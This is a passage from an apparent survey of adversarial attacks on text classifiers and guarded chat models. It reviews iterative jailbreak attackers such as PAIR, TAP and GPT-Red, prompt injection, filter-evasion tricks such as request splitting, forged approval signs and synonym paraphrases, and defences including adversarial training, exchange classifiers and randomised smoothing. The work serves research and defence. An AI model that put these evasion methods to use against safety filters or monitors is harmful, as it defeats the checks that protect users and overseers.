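All the attacks described so far start over with each text. An attacker can also use what it learned from earlier texts, as XARELLO did by training on many texts before the attack. A language model can do this without training if its prompt includes the results of earlier attempts. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, tested such an attacker against a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. They report that the probe missed 8.0 percent of the texts in the attacker's first batch but 63.6 percent in the later half of its batches.

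Feedback from several texts can be more informative than feedback from one. An attack on a single text ends at the first success, so the attacker can use only feedback from failures. An attacker that keeps its history when it moves to another text can also reuse what worked. Bethany and colleagues found four patterns in their successful rewrites, which suggests that some lessons would carry over between texts. Their attacker discarded its history after each claim, so it had to rediscover those patterns every time.

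An attacker that learns from earlier texts mostly looks for faults that affect many texts. To show that this learning improves the attacker, a tester can compare it with the same attacker run on the same texts in the same order, but with its memory cleared after each text.

The two kinds of feedback also call for different limits on users. A platform that blocks repeated submissions of nearly the same text makes it harder for an attacker to learn how to revise that text. To hinder an attacker who submits each text once and uses what they learn on the next, the platform also needs to count how many different texts it has blocked from each account.

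## How do these attacks carry over to chat models and their filters?

A rewritten request to a guarded chat model has to pass the input filter, draw a useful answer from the chat model, and get that answer past the output filter, whereas a rewritten film review only has to change one classification. *SoK*, a survey of guard models by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), measures both the share of attempts that the guard model lets through (the pass-guardrail rate) and the share that also end in a harmful answer (the attack success rate).

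The middle stage, the chat model, is new. A sentiment classifier always returns a label, but a chat model can refuse, misunderstand the rewritten request, or answer a milder question than the attacker intended. The attacker also learns less from a failure. A blocked request usually returns a stock refusal that may look much like the chat model's own, so the attacker may not know which stage to work on.

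### Multiplying three stages

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 rewritten requests. The input filter lets 300 through, the chat model gives useful answers to 60 of those, and the output filter releases 15 of the answers. With these invented numbers, the success rate is

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.015

or 1.5 percent. The second and third factors are conditional rates. The 0.20 is the share of useful answers among requests that passed the input filter, not among all 1,000. A tester who measured each stage separately on all the requests could multiply the results only if the stages failed independently of one another.

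Filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same texts, so their misses usually aren't independent. If two filters each missed 10 percent of attacks independently, 1 percent of attacks would pass both. Suppose instead that each filter misses 82 percent of the same unusual tenth of attacks and 2 percent of the rest, independently within each group. Each still misses 10 percent overall, but about 6.8 percent of attacks pass both.

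Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, give conditional rates for three systems that check both requests and answers. They used prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from a chat model:

| System | Missed at the input | Share of those caught at the output | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, from Meta | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
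| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

The output checks added little in every case. The input checks may have left only the hard cases, or the output checks may be weak in general. Running the output checks on all the answers, including those to prompts the input checks had already caught, would help distinguish these explanations.

A wording that hides the meaning of a request from a filter may also hide it from the chat model, which helps the defender. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, measured this effect on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly when the questions were asked plainly. Its accuracy fell to 49 percent with one kind of disguise and 32.3 percent with another, both of which testers had used against an earlier filter. The researchers expect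 that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

None of these rates is an upper bound on the success of an attacker who gets feedback from the whole service, because that attacker looks for the few rewrites that pass every stage, however rare they are.

### From fixed prompts to revised ones

Early jailbreaks were mostly fixed prompts that people wrote by hand and shared on forums. Anyone could insert a request into one of these templates and submit it. Each use was a single attempt with no feedback, and a filter can learn to recognise the template.

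*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to test another. Both were versions of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. One wrote questions from a prompt that depended on the behaviour under test, and the other replied as a chat partner. A classifier based on a smaller Gopher model then labelled each reply as offensive or not, given the conversation so far.

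In the rest of this history the classifier is the target, but here the target is the chat model, and the classifier judges whether an attack succeeded. An attacker trained on the classifier's scores may learn to exploit its mistakes, as the trained paraphrasers exploited weaknesses in their rewards.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacking model sends the target a prompt and uses the reply to write the next one. Neither model's weights change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that PAIR finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement on GCG, a gradient-guided attack. PAIR worked against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but struggled against Llama 2 and the first two versions of Claude, which had stronger safety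 training.

Later that year, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP. PAIR follows a single line of revisions, but TAP writes several variations in each round and continues until one works or it reaches a maximum depth (*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, 2025). A second model, the evaluator, helps prune the variations. TAP often needed fewer than 30 queries. It also kept a high success rate against chat models of the time, with fewer than 50 queries, when Llama Guard checked their answers and replaced undesirable ones with a refusal.

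Revision also makes prompts harder for a filter to recognise. GuardrailAgent, which compares each prompt with known jailbreaks, detected every prompt built from two well-known role-play templates. It detected 78 to 91 percent of TAP's prompts and 70 to 77 percent of PAIR's, depending on the chat model they targeted. Chang and colleagues explain that prompts from one template have nearly the same meaning, while those from PAIR and TAP vary much more. Both attacks' prompts were designed to fool the chat model, without feedback from GuardrailAgent, so these figures don't show how well it would resist attacks that used its feedback.

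### An attacker trained by self-play

In PAIR and TAP, the attacking model retains nothing from one request to the next. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Training it took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

GPT-Red mostly carries out prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email, or other material that a chat model reads while doing a task for a user, and the model follows them. The user is the victim. GPT-Red's training also included jailbreaks, but fewer of them, so its results are better evidence about the training method than about paraphrased requests.

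In self-play, the attacker and the defenders train against each other. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defending model, a goal for the attacker, and the one place where the attacker may insert text.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender and sees the results, often including the probabilities of the words in the defender's output. It then submits a final version.
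3. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, such as those that change something a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn a reward of 0.
4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task. Both models update their weights.

The second step gives GPT-Red feedback within each attack, and the fifth lets it apply what it learned to new ones. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the second step helps, using a language model they didn't train. With the same number of queries, attacks revised using earlier results succeeded more often than independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries rose.

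For jailbreaks, the reward measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, so the attacker gets credit for partial progress. To prevent false successes, the system rejects conversations that no plausible user would have. It also rejects requests that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for it in another form, because the answer would tell the user nothing new. Ordinary paraphrase attacks don't have this second problem.

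Self-play also reduced the collapse and overfitting that affected the trained paraphrasers. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more likely to settle on one kind of attack. Self-play against a single defender often led to the same narrowing, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including models robust to different types of attack. In a related experiment with nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed, attacks found against one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

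GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition and succeeded more often than human attackers had. The older GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did better with access. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 worked through ten tasks and could apply lessons from one to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

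### What GPT-Red's attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. Its earlier models, from GPT-5.2 on, had trained on attacks from weaker versions of the attacker. Wallace and colleagues report four main results:

- In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 percent of the time against GPT-5.6, after a steady fall since GPT-5.3.
- GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and the researchers kept the stronger half for testing, along with some entire datasets and a whole field of use, agentic coding. It resisted more than 50 percent of attacks in each of these tests, and 89 percent in the best case.
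- It resisted 95.9 percent of one difficult class of direct attacks, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1.
- It resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, once the researchers had corrected one grading error.

These are large gains, but OpenAI measured them on its own model, and mostly with its own attacker. The first result comes from a live attack, in which GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attempts. But GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. However, the test left out a deployed service's additional protections, so real attackers might succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

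### Why old attacks make a weak test

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were stand-alone filters, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three and 71 percent against the fourth.

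Many of the original evaluations used static tests, which replay a fixed list of known attacks. Developers may have trained a defence on the same or similar attacks, so a good result may only show that it recognises them, and real attackers can write new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public test sets were often among the easiest to break.

Failing a static test still proves that a defence is weak, and an operator can easily rerun the list of old attacks after every update to check that nothing has got worse. But passing is little evidence that a defence will stop new attacks. GPT-5.6's perfect result against the human-written competition attacks came from a static test, as did GuardrailAgent's main result, a detection rate of 93.9 percent. GuardrailAgent also had the advantage that its stored examples included prompts written by PAIR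 and GCG, two of the attacks in the test.

### Reading an answer together with its question

The best evidence for stronger filters comes from tests in which human attackers could change their approach as they went. Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

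The older version used one classifier for requests and another that saw only the answers. Testers had found ways to split a request into harmless-looking parts, and to draw out answers that made sense only alongside the question. The newer version uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

A filter can judge an answer better if it also sees the question. Suppose a film site wants to block spoilers. The answer "The butler, in the last ten minutes" gives away the ending if the question was "Who is the murderer?" but not if it was "Who has the best scene?" A filter that sees only the answer has to block it in both cases or allow it in both.

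An exchange classifier can also catch a request it missed at first, because it keeps checking as the chat model writes. If the model has to reassemble a scattered request before answering it, the reassembled version may be easier to recognise.

Each tester looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on all eight of the study's target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed enough answers to more than five of the questions. An answer was detailed enough if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer.

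| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost, older version = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

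The exchange classifier's rate of vulnerabilities per query is about half that of the older version, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four, so finding two could easily be luck. The three newer systems together give stronger evidence of an improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, where the older rate would have produced about 19. The comparison isn't exact, because the systems protected different chat models and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through.

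The last two systems save money by using a cheap classifier on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Many false alarms from the cheap classifier are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the production system, it sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the better classifier.

Unlike the earlier calculation, where an attack had to get past every filter, this arrangement lets an attack through if it gets past the first classifier. The second, better classifier checks only what the first one flags, so the whole system can't catch more attacks than the first classifier does. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. That was a static check, but testers then attacked the complete system.

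The production system first screens exchanges with a probe of the chat model's internal activity, which takes little compute. When the probe flags an exchange, the system averages its score with a separate language-model classifier's, giving the two nearly equal weight. On about 7,000 old jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. This supports the earlier point about shared misses, since a second filter adds more if it makes different mistakes.

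Nobody in the testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. But the programme had also found no universal jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer in as much detail as an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The results are good evidence that attacks on the newer filters take more effort, but weaker evidence that a determined expert would fail.

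### Paraphrases tuned to one stage

Chang and colleagues tested paraphrases more directly. GuardrailAgent checks each prompt in two ways. It first compares the prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and flags it if it is too similar. It then compares the prompt with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. A separate check compares the chat model's answer with about 900 answers to earlier jailbreaks.

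The researchers had GPT-4o-mini replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt differed enough from the known ones to pass the first check. The target was ChatGLM3-6B, a small chat model with weak protections of its own.

| Result | Original prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | not reported | 16.1% |
| Passed both input checks | 6.9% | 3.3% |
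| Produced a jailbreak | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing got 232 prompts past the first check, but only 48 of these passed the second, and 20 ended in a jailbreak. The overall success rate was lower than with the original prompts. Among prompts that passed both input checks, about 71 percent of the originals produced a jailbreak, compared with 42 percent of the paraphrased ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonyms weakened features that made the prompts work, which fits the loss of accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

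The search that produced the 1.4 percent success rate used feedback only from the first check. It stopped at the first version that passed, even if the second check would have blocked that version or the chat model wouldn't have answered it. The later stages therefore faced attacks designed for a different target, so that figure is closer to a transfer rate than to the success rate of an adaptive attack, which could be higher.

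An attack on the whole system would continue after a rewrite passed the first check, use the results from the later stages to choose the next rewrite, and stop only when one had passed them all or the query budget ran out. It might still fail, because the second check looks for general strategies instead of particular wordings. Synonyms may not help against that check, but this experiment doesn't test whether they do.

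GuardrailAgent also wrongly blocked 1.6 percent of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1 percent for Llama Guard 4. Most of these prompts were simple instructions that ChatGPT wrote, so the false alarm rate on real traffic could be quite different.

### When robustness doesn't carry over

A filter that resists attacks on one task may not resist them on another. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same attacks to several systems and compared the results across tasks. One was Jev, the multiple-choice question-answering model that Wang, Zhu and Chen had used to detect machine-written text. Five were general-purpose language models, and the others were safety filters.

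Some of the attacks added false signs that an earlier check had approved the text. None of eight such forgeries got a harmful request past Jev. But when two of them were added to phishing emails that Jev had flagged, 19 and 24 percent of the emails got through, and combining the two raised the share to 29 percent. A different attack added a sentence that narrowed a harmful request to something milder.

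The table compares the two tasks. The attack columns count only texts that the system had flagged before the attack.

| System | Harmful requests flagged | Passed after the milder request | Phishing flagged | Passed after the combined forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 54% | 61% | 28% |
| Three GLM models | 81–89% | 15–28% | 77–81% | 8–11% |

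Jev was clearly more robust than the two GPT models on harmful requests, but not on phishing. The GLM models resisted the forgery best and had also detected the most phishing before the attack. Jev's 29 percent is only 18 of 62 emails, with a margin of error from 18 to 40 percent, so its small differences from the GPT models could be due to chance.

The second column may also overstate how often the GPT models made a mistake. If a paraphrased message asks for something milder than the original, a judge may be right to let it pass. Whether the attack succeeded depends on what the chat model would then write. Li and colleagues didn't measure that, so these figures cover only the first of the three stages.

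Jev also wrongly flagged 27 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the language models. These requests came from a set designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms.

Filters built for safety weren't necessarily harder to fool. Adding one sentence that played down the threat made Llama Guard 3 miss 62 percent of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. In a test on prompt injections, the same sentence made Prompt Guard 2, another of Meta's filters, more likely to flag them.

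Li and colleagues also submitted the same unaltered texts several times. Jev's decision changed on 1 percent of the harmful and harmless requests and on none of the emails, while the language models' decisions changed on 4.0 to 8.6 percent of texts. A 5 percent attack success rate against one of those models may therefore be just noise, but against Jev it would probably be a real effect. Any test that counts changed verdicts needs this baseline if the target's answers vary, but few of the other studies in this history report one.

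Li and colleagues think Jev resists attacks when there is a clear rule to check, such as whether a request involves a listed kind of harm, whereas phishing requires an overall judgement based on the sender, links, urgency and tone. This is plausible, but the two tasks also used different decision rules. A harmful request passed only if Jev gave a probability below 0.35 for each of four kinds of harm, while an email passed if a single probability fell below 0.5. The same forgery could therefore have shifted Jev's probabilities equally in both tasks but changed the verdict in only one. The decision rules can't explain the whole difference, because two of the forgeries raised the probabilities of harm Jev gave to harmful requests. Comparing the probabilities before and after each attack in both tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the decision rules.

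## What makes a classifier harder to evade?

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means retraining the classifier on the attacks that fooled it. It gave modest results against TPRL, since every retrained classifier still mislabelled more than half of that attack's rewrites. But Kassem and Saad retrained each classifier only once, on the output of one attacker. Other projects have retrained on several kinds of attack or over many rounds.

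### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a filter that was meant to almost never miss. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, and the filter rejects the new sentence if it introduces a physical injury to any character. The team chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training.

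They trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each:

- Contractors wrote stories with injuries by hand while watching the classifier's score, and could submit a story once the score fell below 0.05. This added 1,492 texts to the training data.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten stories, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 texts.
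- Contractors rewrote stories with the help of a tool, which added 4,904 texts. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and listed replacements in order of how far they would lower it.

The tool works much like BERT-Attack, except that a person chooses the changes and judges the meaning.

Other contractors then labelled all the new texts. They found an injury in 62 percent of the tool-assisted rewrites and 46 percent of the handwritten stories, but in only 21 percent of the paraphrases. Many paraphrases had probably got past the classifier because they no longer contained the injury. These paraphrases were still useful as harmless examples, but if the researchers had assumed that a paraphrase keeps its label, they would have trained the classifier on thousands of wrong labels.

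The main result is the average time a contractor needed to find a story that fooled the classifier:

| Method | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes, but both methods clearly took longer. The final classifier also resisted rewrites that had fooled earlier versions. Rewrites that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that training fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

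Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test set with 2,447 injuries, the original classifier missed two and the retrained versions missed two or three.

A few months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) regretted the positive tone of the team's first announcement and said they had not produced a classifier that was "actually adversarially robust". A colleague using the tool needed only about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, to which the classifier assigned a 0.10 percent probability of injury.

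Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, the extra minutes show that the same people with the same tool found the classifier harder to fool, but not that it had become better at recognising injuries. He blamed the training process for several weaknesses. The instructions rewarded contractors for getting the lowest possible score, so they mostly wrote borderline cases and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, which let contractors reuse a few simple tricks.

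The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and had barely learned from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted more than 99 percent of the tool-assisted rewrites that the team set aside for validation, although most of them described injuries. The filter caught the attacks it did only because its actual threshold was far lower.

### Many small rounds

One of Ziegler's suggestions was to retrain much more often, on small batches of fresh attacks. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, did this with an automated attacker and a guard model. The guard went through 20 rounds of 500 examples each. A round works as follows:

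1. The attacker disguises harmful requests so that they look harmless to the guard, and harmless ones so that they look harmful. It makes up to 20 attempts at each and stops when the guard makes a mistake.
2. A separate language model compares each disguised request with the original and discards it if the task or the correct label has changed.
3. The guard trains on 25 harmful and 225 harmless disguised requests, together with the 250 originals.
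4. The attacker uses what worked and what failed to update its collection of strategies for the next round.

The attacker's weights stay the same. The attacker keeps an explicit list of strategies, which grew from 50 to 200 over the project, and learns which strategy to try after another has failed.

Harmless requests make up 90 percent of the training examples because a guard can otherwise learn to block anything that looks disguised. Qi and colleagues tested this by leaving the harmless requests out of training. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each version let through. The everyday questions are about practical tasks, and the lookalikes are harmless requests on topics that resemble harmful ones.

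| Training data | Everyday questions | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Without disguised harmless requests | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| Without any harmless requests | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful requests than the complete one. A test that measured only misses would therefore have favoured a guard that blocks about 42 percent of everyday questions.

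The complete guard caught 95.0 percent of harmful requests on average across nine public collections, up from 84.7 percent for the model it started from. Training on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker reached 89.6 percent, so roughly half of the gain was possible without a changing attacker. Training on fresh attacks from an attacker that didn't evolve gave 90.3 or 92.5 percent, depending on how many strategies that attacker had.

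Those nine collections are fixed lists of prompts, so they are a weak test. A better test applied 30 strategies, from attack families that the researchers had kept out of training, to 100 new requests. The guard saved at the 50-strategy stage missed 54 percent of these attacks, and the final guard missed 26 percent. When the attacker kept its original 50 strategies throughout training, the final guard missed 49 percent. This is good evidence that training on varied attacks helps a guard catch unfamiliar ones.

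But the 26 percent comes from a single set of prompts that nobody adapted to the guard. An attacker who could revise the failed prompts would presumably get more of them through. Qi and colleagues found that newly evolved attacks kept exposing weaknesses in the guards they had saved. Language models also checked the labels and meaning, which risks shared mistakes.

### Training both sides' weights

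In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also trained the attacker's weights. Their defender is a chat model that learns to refuse rather than a filter, so an attack succeeds only if it gets the model to give a harmful answer.

They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker makes several attempts at the same goal and the update compares them with one another. The push towards or away from an attempt with reward r is

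advantage = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. The average does the work of the baseline in REINFORCE. If four attempts earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their advantages are about −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 1.7, so the attacker moves strongly towards the last one. If all four earn the same reward, the group teaches it nothing.

The attacker and defender took turns training for ten steps, with the other model frozen. The defender earned rewards for withholding harmful content and also for answering harmless questions helpfully, since it could otherwise have done well by refusing everything. When both models began untrained, the defender soon dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones, so the attacker needed a head start.

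The researchers trained one defender against an attacker with 7 billion parameters and another against one with 14 billion. The first four rows show how often prompts from public collections drew a harmful answer, so lower is better. The last row shows how often the defender answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Test | Before training | Smaller attacker | Larger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
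| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

The stronger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender rejected more than twice as many harmless requests. On another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the acceptance rate fell much less, from 95.6 to 93.6 percent.

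Training helped least on DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is because their attacker had settled on a narrow set of framings, as Wong's and Roth's paraphrasers did, so the defender never trained against anything like the DAN prompts. Two published remedies for this narrowing didn't restore the variety. DARWIN avoids the problem with an explicit list of strategies, and OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders partly to avoid it too.

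A defender trained alongside one attacker can still be weak against another. Qi and colleagues ran DARWIN's attacker against four chat models from two earlier joint-training projects, and it succeeded on 92 to 100 percent of requests, with an average of 3 to 21 queries. They didn't test Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender, whose own results come from fixed prompts, so it's unclear how well it would resist an adaptive attacker.

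### Telling the attacker less

An operator can also limit what attackers learn from the classifier without changing the classifier itself. The simplest way is to return a label instead of a score. This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, as Maheshwary and colleagues' results against BERT show.

Rounding the scores is a weaker compromise. In the earlier TextFooler example, deleting "wastes" lowered a review's score from 0.96 to 0.58, and deleting "dull" lowered it to 0.71. An attacker who saw only 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7 would still have known which words to replace.

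Query limits work well against attacks that need many attempts. If a platform closes an account after ten blocked submissions, an attack that needs 400 queries for each success would use up about 40 accounts to get one text through. DARWIN's attacker learns only whether each attempt passed, yet it needed an average of 2.7 to 8.9 queries per request against two published guard models. At those rates, a single account would get one to six texts through before the platform closed it.

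That attacker needs so few queries because it tests new strategies on an open model on its own computer, where no platform can count the attempts, and reuses what it learned from earlier requests. A limit on attempts per text would therefore hardly affect it.

Strict limits also affect innocent people. If the filter blocks 1 percent of harmless comments, someone who posts 1,000 of them will have about ten blocked. The platform would therefore have to count only blocks within a short period, and an attacker could get around the limit by spreading out attempts or opening more accounts.

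### Spotting an attack in progress

A run of similar submissions is a sign of an attack. All 14 queries in the TextFooler example were versions of one seven-word sentence. A platform could keep an embedding of each recent submission and flag an account when many of its submissions lie close together, especially if the filter has blocked most of them.

Paraphrases share fewer words, but each must keep the original's meaning, so a good measure of meaning should place them close together. Current measures make many mistakes, though, and an attacker could look for rewrites that these measures treat as unrelated. The attacker could also make the pattern harder to see by spreading the attempts over several accounts or mixing them with unrelated posts.

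Honest users produce similar runs when they revise a comment after a warning, so an alarm might trigger a delay or a human check rather than a ban.

A defence can also change during an attack. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes one for chat models that keeps learning as the attacker revises its prompts. In its tests, the model's outputs stayed closer to refusals than to harmful answers as the attack progressed. With Prompt Restoration, an older defence, the outputs gradually became less like refusals. The comparison uses BERTScore, which doesn't measure whether an answer is harmful.

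### Misleading the attacker

A defender can make the attacker's feedback wrong instead of withholding it. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to multi-turn jailbreaks, where the attacker's own judge model scores each reply for how close it comes to the harmful goal, and the attacker uses the score to revise its next message.

D-Judge in effect uses adversarial paraphrases against the attacker's classifier. It rewrites the chat model's replies before they reach the user, keeping the meaning but choosing wording that makes a harmless reply look more harmful to that classifier. A separate check rejects any rewrite unless it and the original imply each other.

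The training also resembles that of a learned attacker. Gong and colleagues collected pairs of replies that had the same meaning but that Llama Guard scored differently for harmfulness, and trained a rewriting model on them. They then trained it further to prefer rewrites with higher scores. The training relies on which of two replies looks more harmful, because the defender doesn't know which judge an attacker will use and scores can vary greatly between judges.

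Suppose a judge scores replies from 1 to 5 and the attacker moves on only when a reply beats the best score so far. Without the D-Judge defence, the scores might rise from 1 to 2, 3 and finally 5. If D-Judge makes the first harmless reply look like a 4, the attacker will reject later replies that score 2 or 3, even though they are real progress. If it makes a harmless reply look like a 5, the attacker declares success and stops without a harmful reply.

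Gong and colleagues report that D-Judge lowered the success rates of all seven attacks they tried against GPT-4o. Five of these attacks take several turns, and for one of them, X-Teaming, rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced success. This supports the idea that a false signal misdirects the search, since the later replies reached the attacker unaltered.

An attacker who knows about D-Judge might be able to counter it by continuing after an apparent success, having another model restate each reply in neutral language before judging it, or reading the replies. The defence also lowers the quality of answers to ordinary users, which pass through the same rewriting model, though Gong and colleagues describe the loss on harmless tasks as small.

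A comment filter doesn't produce a reply that it could rewrite, but it could mislead an attacker by showing a blocked comment only to its author. The attacker could detect this by checking from a second account. Graham-Cumming used a web bug to get similar independent confirmation in 2004.

### Guarantees by random copies

Unlike these defences, randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against future attacks, but only for a limited set of changes to the text. The classifier makes many randomly altered copies of a text, labels each one, and returns the most common label. A small edit to the original then affects only some of those labels.

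One version hides most of the words in each copy. If each copy of an n-word text shows k words at random, and an attacker replaces d of the n words, the share of copies that hide every replaced word is

C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Those copies are the same as before the attack, so their votes can't change. Even if all the other copies switched sides, the vote for the original label could fall by no more than 1 minus this share.

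Suppose each copy of the earlier 13-word review, "The plot drags, the jokes fall flat, and I left before the end," shows three words, and the classifier labels 95 percent of the copies negative.

| Words replaced | Copies that hide all of them | Lowest possible negative vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 72% |
| 2 | 58% | 53% |
| 3 | 42% | 37% |

Replacing one or two words can never change the majority. The guarantee doesn't cover three replacements, although an attacker who makes three might still fail. Showing fewer words strengthens the guarantee but makes the labels less accurate. The 95 percent in this example is unrealistically high, because a copy that shows only "the", "and" and "before" gives no information about the film. In practice, the classifier has to estimate the vote from a sample of copies, so each text takes many runs and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

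This guarantee doesn't cover free paraphrases. The successful rewrite of that review, which ended with the writer "on the bus home well before the credits", had 22 words and kept hardly any of the original ones in place. Every copy could be different, so the calculation puts no limit on how far the vote might fall. A guarantee for paraphrases would need a definition of every text with the same meaning, and nobody has a reliable test for that or a list of such texts.

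The guarantee also ensures only that the label stays the same, so the label can still be wrong. If the guarantee holds for any single word replacement in "The film is not worth seeing", the classifier must give the same label to "The film is now worth seeing". Some versions avoid this by allowing only swaps from a fixed list of synonyms, but then the guarantee doesn't cover words that aren't on the list.

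SmoothLLM applies a related idea to chat models, combining the results of several randomly altered copies of a prompt. Gong and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce sensitivity to brittle attacks, which stop working when a few characters change. A fluent paraphrase is usually less brittle. Bethany and colleagues instead simplified texts before classifying them, which targets the kind of change a paraphrase makes but offers no guarantee.

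### The price of a stricter threshold

An operator can always catch more paraphrases by lowering the score at which the filter acts. Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments a day, of which 1,000 are abusive, and 100 of those are adversarial paraphrases. These results are invented:

| Threshold | Ordinary abuse missed (of 900) | Paraphrased abuse missed (of 100) | Harmless comments blocked (of 99,000) |
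|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 180 | 90 | 99 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 70 | 990 |
| 0.10 | 27 | 40 | 9,900 |

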